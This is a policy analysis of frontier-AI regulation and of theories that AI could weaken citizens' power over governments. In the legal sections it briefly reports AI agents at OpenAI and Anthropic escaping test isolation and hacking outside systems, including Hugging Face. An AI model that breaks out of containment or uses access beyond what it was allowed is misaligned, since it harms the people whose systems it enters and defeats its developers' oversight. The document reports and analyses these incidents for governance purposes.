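While Congress was stuck, the White House turned to promises. The pact of 29 September 2026 is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of checks:

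1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

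The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the pact, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer plans to review 1% of its agents' transcripts and does so, an honest auditor could report that the control works as intended, even though the developer never looks at the other 99%. The text also doesn't name the auditors. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) cites a complaint by Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute that the companies both wrote the principles and hire the auditor. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman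 from California, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for companies that break the pact. A regulator might still accuse a company of deceiving customers if the company advertised controls it did not have. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which handles that kind of deception.

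Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He was using the government's lack of expertise as a reason to leave the checking to the companies, an arrangement that gives the government little incentive to develop that expertise.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the pact "in many ways a positive step". The pact covers training as well as release, so hacking during a test clearly falls within its first commitment. Companies also sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it would not release its latest model because its own tests had found safety risks.

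AI companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that the companies meant them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three years later, no such federal regulations existed and several of the same companies were signing again. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft accepted ten more principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

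That month, Microsoft also made a stronger request in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law".

### What the binding laws require

SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws (full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

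Each company, rather than the state, writes its own safety standard, and the law punishes the company for breaking it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is a real gain, but it also rewards companies for promising less. A developer that pledges to have outsiders test every model breaks the law if it skips one, while a developer that never made the pledge can legally skip the same test. Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

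The duty to report incidents is narrower still. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously injured. Consider whether OpenAI would have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026:

- Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the agents stole no parameters.
- Loss of control over a model also counts only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt.
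- Harm from a "catastrophic risk" requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack came nowhere near this.
- Deception counts if a model uses it against its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This might apply, since the agents broke out of their isolation, but OpenAI's lawyers could contest every part of it.

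An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have covered more incidents. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They limited several kinds of incident to cases that caused actual harm, dropped independent audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million.

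New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the governor signed it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version counted a critical failure of a developer's technical controls as an incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In 2026 the legislature replaced the entire text with one closer to California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Large developers must also file a disclosure with a state office and share the office's running costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

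Illinois then adopted a measure that California had given up. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
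| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | The Commission can evaluate models |
| Highest first fine | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

None of the three state laws provides for regular inspections by the state. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

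### What a fine costs a large developer

New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so this fine always costs them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and far less for the companies that matter most. The table treats one euro as one dollar.

| Annual revenue | Highest first fine in New York | Share of revenue | Highest fine in the EU |
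|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| $5 billion | $1 million | 0.02% | $150 million |
| $25 billion | $1 million | 0.004% | $750 million |

At its early 2026 rate of $25 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million every 21 minutes.

Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping a test it had promised to run, and thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught. The expected fine in New York is $500,000, so skipping the test pays. Under the original $10 million limit, the expected fine would have been $5 million, and skipping the test would still have paid. At the EU's maximum for a company of this size, the expected fine would be $375 million.

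The tenfold cut in the American fines mattered less than the decision to set them in dollars rather than as a percentage. A fixed fine becomes less significant as a company grows.

The American fines may still matter. A court could count several violations separately. Twenty unreported incidents in New York could cost $58 million if the first counted as a first violation and the rest as repeat violations, though that is still less than 0.25% of $25 billion. A proven violation could also drive away customers or help investors who sue a company for misleading them. And regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, so a developer should expect to pay less than the EU's largest figure.

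### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, about four months after it happened. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI employees reportedly warned their managers months earlier, and those warnings could help prove this.

Ordinary liability law already uses the idea of foreseeable harm, and it doesn't require fifty victims or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, so its narrow definition of an incident doesn't protect OpenAI from older and broader rules. A class action in San Francisco relies on one of these older laws. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud law, and argues that the company can't defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

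These cases weaken the claim that law always trails technology. General laws can apply to a new product on its first day, which avoids the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. A ban on breaking into other people's computers, for example, can cover AI agents even if the legislature never foresaw them. But general laws usually work only after someone has been harmed, and judges may take years to decide how a rule written for human hackers applies to a company whose software did the hacking. The cases show that the state can take a company to court, but neither had produced a judgment by early December, so they don't yet show that the state can make the company change.

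### The EU and the exemption for research

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

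Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover tests of unreleased models. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so that researchers can experiment without meeting the requirements for a finished product. On this reading, an unreleased model that hacks a company during a test still counts as research, and the European Commission has no authority over it under the Act.

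The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. These companies meant to keep their agents inside one, so this limit may not apply even when an agent enters a hospital's systems. The Commission has a better argument if a model was already on sale when the company tested it. It can also point out that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if development were always exempt.

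If the lawyers are right, the law has a serious gap, since several of the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

Timing may also weaken enforcement. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began only on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that it shouldn't be fined for something it did before then. Investigations can also be slow. The Commission opened a case against Musk's social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that speed, the AI cases would end in late 2028, and Google alone might have released dozens of models by then.

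### Laws that passed over industry opposition

AI companies cannot simply block laws they dislike. California's senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and another technology lobby, the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the senate 52–5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). The EU kept its binding duties for general-purpose models even though three of its largest governments tried to replace them.

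These victories produced weaker laws than those first proposed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. He signed SB 53 but said it "does a little, not enough". SB 53 also had Anthropic's support, so its passage is weaker evidence that a legislature can defeat the whole industry.

Developments since then are more encouraging for people who want stronger rules. California dropped its audit requirement in 2025, and Illinois adopted one less than a year later with almost no votes against. A weak law can give other states a text to copy and improve, and it gets companies used to reporting. The Illinois law is stronger than California's, despite the heavy campaign spending over AI rules that year. This counts against the strongest form of the argument about concentrated power, under which each law should be weaker than the last. However, for a large company, the fines in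 Illinois are just as small as those in California.

### The case for waiting

Delay has also sometimes produced better rules. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI by its use, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed that draft in 2022, the Act would have been badly suited to ChatGPT within months.

Early rules can also become entrenched, especially if established businesses benefit from them. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk in front of them with a red flag. These rules benefited railways and stagecoaches, and Parliament did not lift the main restrictions on light vehicles until 1896.

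Critics of AI safety laws make much the same argument. According to another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they say that the evidence is too limited and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. Their argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because *p* in the earlier calculation has risen. Ziosi observes that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become "serious, documented concerns", including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

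The argument for waiting to regulate applies mainly to rules that dictate how companies must build their models, which can be harmful if they turn out to be wrong. Reporting duties place little burden on companies, and without them legislators may learn nothing by waiting. California's emergency services office must start sending the legislature a yearly summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. The law requires the office to leave out the companies' names, and it defines these incidents so narrowly that the first summary could contain none.

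## What citizens lose when governments need their work less

Voters can demand stronger laws than these, but voting has never been citizens' only way to influence a government. In April 1893, Belgian workers went on strike after parliament rejected votes for all men. Parliament gave way within a week, and the electorate grew about tenfold, although wealthier and better-educated men received extra votes. Most of the strikers couldn't yet vote, but they had influence because the mines and factories stopped without them.

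*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly to describe a bargain between governments and citizens. A government needs citizens to run the economy, pay taxes and serve in the army. Because citizens can refuse, rulers have a reason to offer them schools, legal rights and a share in decisions. The United States, for example, lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

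If AI took over much of this work, a government could come to depend more on AI companies and less on everyone else. Citizens might keep all their legal rights but lose some of their power to make the government respect them.

### Four versions of the argument

Bell and Korinek's argument in *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) assumes the least about what AI can do. In their account, AI lowers the value of some people's work while the gains go mainly to others, so inequality rises. Wealthy people gain influence, corruption and populism spread, and a weakened democracy does less to reduce inequality, which then rises further. Bell and Korinek think a shock such as mass displacement of workers could speed up this cycle until society settles into a new state in which income gaps are much larger and ordinary citizens have less political influence. The cycle can also run in reverse, since policies that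 strengthen democracy may reduce inequality.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a much more extreme outcome, which he calls a tail risk. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes three "amplifiers" that could turn an ordinary wave of automation into a catastrophe:

- **Economic concentration.** Governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules in order to win a race with other countries, and the companies absorb much of the economy. They can then cut off a country's supply of AI labour, which would work like a national strike called by the owners.
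- **Broken institutions.** European elites accepted wider suffrage partly because unrest threatened production. Elites with AI and robots would have less to fear from unrest and no economic reason to pay for public schools or hospitals.
- **A collapse in human productivity.** Suppose an AI system goes from beating half of all programmers to beating 85% of them. Some students decide that programming isn't worth learning, so the next generation is weaker, and the same system might beat 95% of it without having improved at all.

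Only the concentration amplifier depends on the leading AI companies keeping their competitors out. Elites could stop needing workers even if powerful AI became cheap and anyone could run it.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments invest in people partly because educated, healthy workers produce more that can be taxed. A government that drew its revenue from AI would get no such return. Drago and Laine compare such a government to a state that lives on oil. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil does, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army. Even if parents always want human teachers, they argue, the government would have no incentive to fund the schools.

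In these three versions some people gain power at the expense of others, but Kulveit and colleagues think everyone could lose it. They argue that institutions serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions can't operate without human workers. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI, since those that refuse fall behind. No one has to plan this, and even company owners might end up with little control. People could become richer while deciding less and less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs.

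| | Who gains power | How far automation must go |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality loop | Wealthy people | Far enough to widen income gaps sharply |
| Three amplifiers | A small elite and the AI sector | Nearly all work, including much physical work |
| Intelligence curse | Governments and companies that earn from AI | Most paid work |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly no human group | Most work in the economy, culture and government |

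The inequality loop is the easiest of the four to observe today and would be the easiest to interrupt. The other three concern a world that doesn't exist yet. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment or political turmoil could stop investment in AI long before people had lost their influence.

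### If taxable wages fell by a quarter

The US government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on individuals. In the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes brought in $2,831 billion of its $3,320 billion in revenue, or 85%, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Company taxes brought in 6%. The share from individuals is a little higher than it would be over a full year because these months include April, when many people settle their annual tax bills.

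Most of this money, $2,228 billion, reached the Treasury through withholding, mainly by employers from their workers' pay. Suppose taxable wages and withheld taxes both fell by a quarter, and the government raised company taxes to fill the $557 billion gap.

| Federal revenue over seven months, $ billion | Actual | Wages down by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld taxes | 2,228 (67%) | 1,671 (50%) |
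| Other income and payroll taxes | 603 (18%) | 603 (18%) |
| Company taxes | 197 (6%) | 754 (23%) |
| Customs duties and everything else | 292 (9%) | 292 (9%) |
| Total | 3,320 | 3,320 |

Company tax revenue would have to rise almost fourfold, and higher profits would cover only part of the increase. Americans earn roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so a quarter of seven months' pay is about $1.9 trillion. If companies kept all of it as taxable profit, the current 21% rate would raise about $400 billion. To cover the whole increase, the government would have to tax the extra profit at about 29%.

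The loss in tax revenue would depend on whose wages fell. Income tax takes a larger share of high pay, so the government would lose more if the cuts fell on well-paid programmers than on shop assistants.

Even after this shock, individuals would still supply more than two-thirds of federal revenue. The new share from companies would not be unusual. Company taxes made up about a fifth of federal revenue in 1962, three years before Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. They have since fallen from 3.5% of GDP to an estimated 1.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President’s Budget in Historical Context*. But the companies of 1962 needed millions of workers to earn their profits. A government that taxes companies heavily still depends on workers as long as those companies need workers to make money.

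Drago and Laine propose using the sources of government revenue as a warning sign. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. They write that the curse is taking hold when ordinary countries' budgets start to look like those of the oil producers. By this test, the United States was moving the opposite way in 2026. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that company tax receipts fell by 24% in the first nine months of the fiscal year, while income and payroll taxes rose. One likely reason is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment at once, just as they are buying huge numbers of chips. The AI boom may therefore be making the government more dependent on workers' taxes for now.

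Carvalho expects that to reverse if AI displaces many workers. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare payments, and the government would have to "strike a deal" with the AI sector. A handful of companies supplying a fifth of the budget could negotiate over what their money pays for, which more than a hundred million separate taxpayers can't easily do.

He also describes how tax revenue could disappear altogether. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, on its workers' pay and on much of what it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that farmed, cooked and cleaned for the family alone, there would be no transactions to tax. This is far-fetched, and a government could respond by taxing the land or the robots. A more immediate problem he raises is that American AI companies can move their recorded profits to tax havens, so a government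 in Europe or Africa could lose the income tax of displaced workers without being able to replace it.

### What happened in oil states

The political scientist Michael Ross provided the best-known evidence that governments with money of their own listen less to their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and region. Countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic five years later. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. He found some support for the idea that rulers with oil use low taxes and generous spending to dampen demands for a say in government. They also spent more on their security forces.

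But Nigeria and Denmark differ in far more than oil, and no statistical model can allow for everything. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past. They used data on 168 countries, in some cases going back to 1800, to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. On the whole they did not, and many of the tests suggested that they became slightly more democratic. Haber and Menaldo thought earlier studies might have the causation backwards, because a badly governed country develops few other industries and ends up relying on oil.

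Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014, allowing for the effect of oil to change over time, and found that oil had hindered democracy only since about 1980. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and had the money to spend.

If Andersen and Ross are right, a valuable resource weakens a government's bargain with its citizens only when the government itself receives the income. The United States today looks more like an oil producer before nationalisation, since private companies receive most of the income from AI and pay little tax on it. This makes the intelligence curse less likely to affect the American government soon, but it doesn't limit the companies' influence.

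A democracy can survive large oil revenues, as Norway's has. Norway found oil in 1969, after more than sixty years as a stable democracy with an honest civil service. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, but the government still taxes incomes heavily, so it still has reason to want people in work. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway. But the countries that lead in AI, apart from China, are already democracies, as Norway was when it found oil. Venezuela is a reason for caution, because it held competitive elections for four decades while relying on oil revenue, and then lost its democracy.

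Autocracies with similar revenue have also treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in the south, which gave him good reason to win people over.

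AI might remove that reason. The comparison with oil probably understates this danger, because oil can pay for police officers but can't replace them. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems and then had less unrest. A ruler with automated police would have less to fear from a revolt, and a coup would need fewer people.

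### Where jobs stand

All four versions depend on AI replacing much of human work, which it has not yet done. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Hiring had stalled, but a government still depends heavily on its country's workers when 96% of the workforce is employed.

The clearest sign of change is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at the same set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed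 groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

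A summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), stresses that these figures don't prove that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks in comparisons between jobs that require similar education. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs appeared before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded.

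Other research is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and Britain. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI, such as a weak economy, probably explains at least part of the decline. Exposure is also hard to measure. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares current models of which occupations are vulnerable and finds that their forecasts differ widely.

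*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, predicted roughly this start. It describes a "pyramid replacement" in which companies first freeze entry-level hiring and then lay off increasingly senior staff. The American data fit the freeze but not the layoffs. Many firms also stop hiring beginners in an ordinary slowdown, so a freeze alone is weak evidence for the rest of the prediction.

Workers could lose bargaining power before AI affects the unemployment rate. If an employer could plausibly replace strikers with AI, a union might settle for less before any jobs are lost. Young people whom nobody hires would also be unable to strike.

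### Votes without wages

A ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. American pensioners mostly do no paid work, yet politicians of both parties are afraid to cut their benefits, partly because so many of them vote. In 2024 about three-quarters of citizens over 65 reported voting, compared with less than half of those aged 18 to 24. A right can also outlast the need that helped to create it. The young men who gained the vote during the Vietnam War kept it after the draft ended in 1973.

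Drago and Laine partly accept this. They write that powerful actors care about people both because people bring in money and because they can remove a leader, by voting or by revolt. An elected president who wants another term has to satisfy voters even if they pay no tax. Their argument is therefore much stronger for autocracies than for countries with fair elections and independent courts. In *AI and democracy*, the political scientist Boix expects AI to divide owners and highly skilled people from other workers in advanced democracies, but he doesn't think this must erode democracy.

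The example of pensioners has limits, though. They have worked and paid taxes, and pensioners have many allies because most younger voters expect to become pensioners one day. A population that had never worked would have to rely on votes alone. Votes also take effect only if officials carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to draft and interpret laws and to advise on which to pass, until it made little difference which politicians were elected.

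Displaced workers might also elect someone who weakens democracy. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. One worker in five would keep their job even if offered up to 120% of their salary to leave it. Among people who expected AI to harm their industry, those who valued work for its purpose, company or status became most convinced that the political system was "rigged". The survey can't show that fear of AI caused the distrust, but it suggests that replacing people's wages might not be enough to prevent the discontent in Bell and Korinek's loop.

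### Income from capital

If AI earns the money, citizens could own shares in it. Someone with enough shares can live well without a wage, and a government that taxed the dividends would still draw its revenue from the public. But ownership is now very unequal. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes research at the International Monetary Fund that modelled the effect of AI on British households. The highest earners held the most wealth and stood to gain most from higher returns on capital. Their jobs were also more likely to be ones that AI would help with rather than replace.

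Sharing ownership of AI or the revenue from it could distribute the gains more fairly, but it would protect people's incomes better than their bargaining power. Workers can stop working without anyone's permission, while citizens who receive dividends from a public fund rely on the government to keep the payments going. Private shares are safer, but their owners still need courts that will enforce property rights against the powerful, so ownership protects citizens best where democracy already works.

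Wages could also rise even as workers receive a smaller share of national income. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from a simple identity:

wage per hour = labour's share of output × output per hour

Suppose an hour of work produces $100 of output and workers receive 60%, or $60. If automation raises output to $130 an hour but cuts the workers' share to 50%, they receive $65. Autor and Kausik estimate that wages in the United States and eleven other rich countries would rise if workers' share of output fell somewhat. In the American data, a 1% fall in that share is associated with a wage rise of about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in workers' share.

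Their result assumes competitive markets. If labour's share falls because companies use market power, they expect wages to fall too. The result also rests on data from before generative AI, when automation still left plenty of work for people. If output no longer needed any human work, labour's share and the wage would both be zero.

Within those limits, the finding is good evidence that automation doesn't have to make workers poor, but it is less informative about power. In the example, workers gain $5 an hour while the owners' income rises from $40 to $65. The government can collect more tax from workers than before even as the owners' share of the economy's income rises from 40% to 50%. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, and Autor and Kausik themselves warn that democracy could suffer if workers don't own a significant part of the capital.

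A milder version of this shift has already happened. Labour's share of American output fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to the government figures that Autor and Kausik cite. Americans kept the vote throughout, and the federal government still gets most of its revenue from them. But if Bell and Korinek are right, Americans lost some of their influence over how the government spends that money.

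## When concentrated power becomes hard to reverse

Citizens who lose influence can sometimes win it back when whatever weakened them passes, such as when a recession ends or a dominant company falls behind its rivals. But economists have modelled how power can become entrenched and outlast its original cause. In some of these models, a society can settle into either of two stable outcomes, so a temporary shock can move it permanently from one to the other.

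### Bénabou's two societies

Among rich democracies, the more unequal ones tend to redistribute less. This is puzzling, because an unequal country has more voters who would gain from redistribution. Bénabou (2000), in *Unequal Societies*, explained the pattern with three assumptions:

- Some redistribution makes society as a whole better off. Poor families can't easily borrow or insure themselves, so a transfer may pay for schooling they couldn't otherwise afford.
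- Parents invest in their children out of what they have left after taxes and transfers, so inequality lasts longer when the government redistributes less.
- Richer people have more political weight than poorer people.

The third assumption fits American data from 1952 to 1988. The richest 5% cast 6.4% of the votes but made up 16.3% of campaign contributors, while the poorest 16% cast 12.2% of the votes and made up 4% of contributors. The contributor figures count people rather than dollars, so they understate the difference in how much money each group gave.

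Suppose five people can vote to pool their incomes and split the total equally, and that pooling also makes the total 10% larger. If they earn 92, 96, 100, 104 and 108, each would end up with 110, so all five vote yes. If they earn 40, 70, 90, 130 and 170, each would still end up with 110, but the two richest would lose money. Those two earn 60% of the income, so if political weight followed income, the greater inequality would be enough to defeat the proposal. In Bénabou's main model, support recovers only when inequality is so high that the poor can outvote the rich despite having less political weight.

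Over several generations, this can produce two stable levels of inequality. In a made-up case, luck adds 12 points of inequality in each generation. If inequality is below 40 points, voters choose redistribution, and only 40% of it passes to the next generation. If it is above 40 points, they reject redistribution, and 80% passes on. Inequality settles at 20 points in a society that redistributes (0.4 × 20 + 12 = 20) and at 60 in one that doesn't (0.8 × 60 + 12 = 60).

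Now suppose a single wave of automation raises inequality in the more equal society.

| Inequality | Shock of 15 | Shock of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 20 | 20 |
| During the shock | 35 | 45 |
| One generation later | 26 | 48 |
| Two generations later | 22.4 | 50.4 |
| In the long run | 20 | 60 |

The smaller shock fades. The larger one pushes inequality past 40, voters give up redistribution, and inequality keeps rising even after the automation stops. One generation later, reducing inequality by just over 8 points would be enough to bring redistribution back, but in the long run it would take a reduction of more than 20 points.

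The loop gain here is 0.4 or 0.8, depending on which side of the threshold the society is on. Both are below 1, so small disturbances die out, but that doesn't guarantee that a society will recover from a large shock.

Bénabou shows that more than one stable outcome exists only if redistribution has large enough benefits relative to its costs and the extra political weight of the rich falls in a middle range. If that weight is too small, the rich can't block redistribution even in an unequal society, and if it is too large, they can keep redistribution low even in a fairly equal one.

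Support for a safety net also depends on the kind of shock. When a risk could hit anyone, more people want insurance and the safety net grows, but once people know who will win and who will lose, the winners oppose it. AI could have either effect. A lawyer and a programmer who both fear for their jobs may vote for generous unemployment benefits, but a lawyer who already owns a large stake in an AI company has less reason to.

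The model is about taxes and schools, and there are other explanations for the difference between American and European welfare states. The model also keeps each income rank's political weight fixed. Bénabou notes that his results would be stronger if political weight grew with wealth itself, which is closer to what critics fear from AI fortunes.

### How an elite can make up for lost votes

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a society in which a small elite can buy more political weight. It distinguishes formal power, which a constitution gives people, from informal power, which comes from money, organisation or weapons. Extending the vote gives ordinary citizens more formal power, but it also gives the elite a reason to invest in informal power.

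Suppose a law that holds down wages costs each of 10,000 workers $100 and gives each of 100 landowners $10,000. A landowner has a hundred times as much at stake as a worker, and one landowner's contribution makes a noticeable difference to a group of 100. So in the model, only the elite spends money on informal power.

If the workers gain the vote, they start each political contest with an advantage. Suppose canceling this advantage would cost the landowners $50,000. In the simplest version of the model, each landowner spends another $500, and the wage law survives as often under democracy as it did under dictatorship.

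Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. The United States abolished slavery and gave Black men the vote, but the plantation economy and its low wages lasted well into the twentieth century. Landowners and their allies kept workers poor and immobile through restrictive laws, intimidation and lynching, and eventually took the vote away from most Black citizens.

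A second version of the model assumes that constitutions are harder to change than economic policy. It can produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy", in which elections continue for a long time but economic rules favour the elite even more often than under dictatorship. The elite spends more in a democracy because it also hopes to end democracy.

Modest reforms can backfire. If democracy gives citizens a slightly larger advantage, the elite has more to fear from it and may spend enough to increase its own control. If the advantage is large enough, the elite no longer gains by spending, and democracy can become permanent.

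The elite cancels out citizens' entire gain from democracy only assuming that a dollar buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If it buys less, democracy helps citizens, though the elite still undoes part of the gain.

The model also assumes that members of the elite share one interest. AI companies do share an interest in getting permits for data centres, but their interests differ on safety laws. Acemoglu and Robinson find that competitive markets weaken an elite's hold on politics because the elite has less profit to protect.

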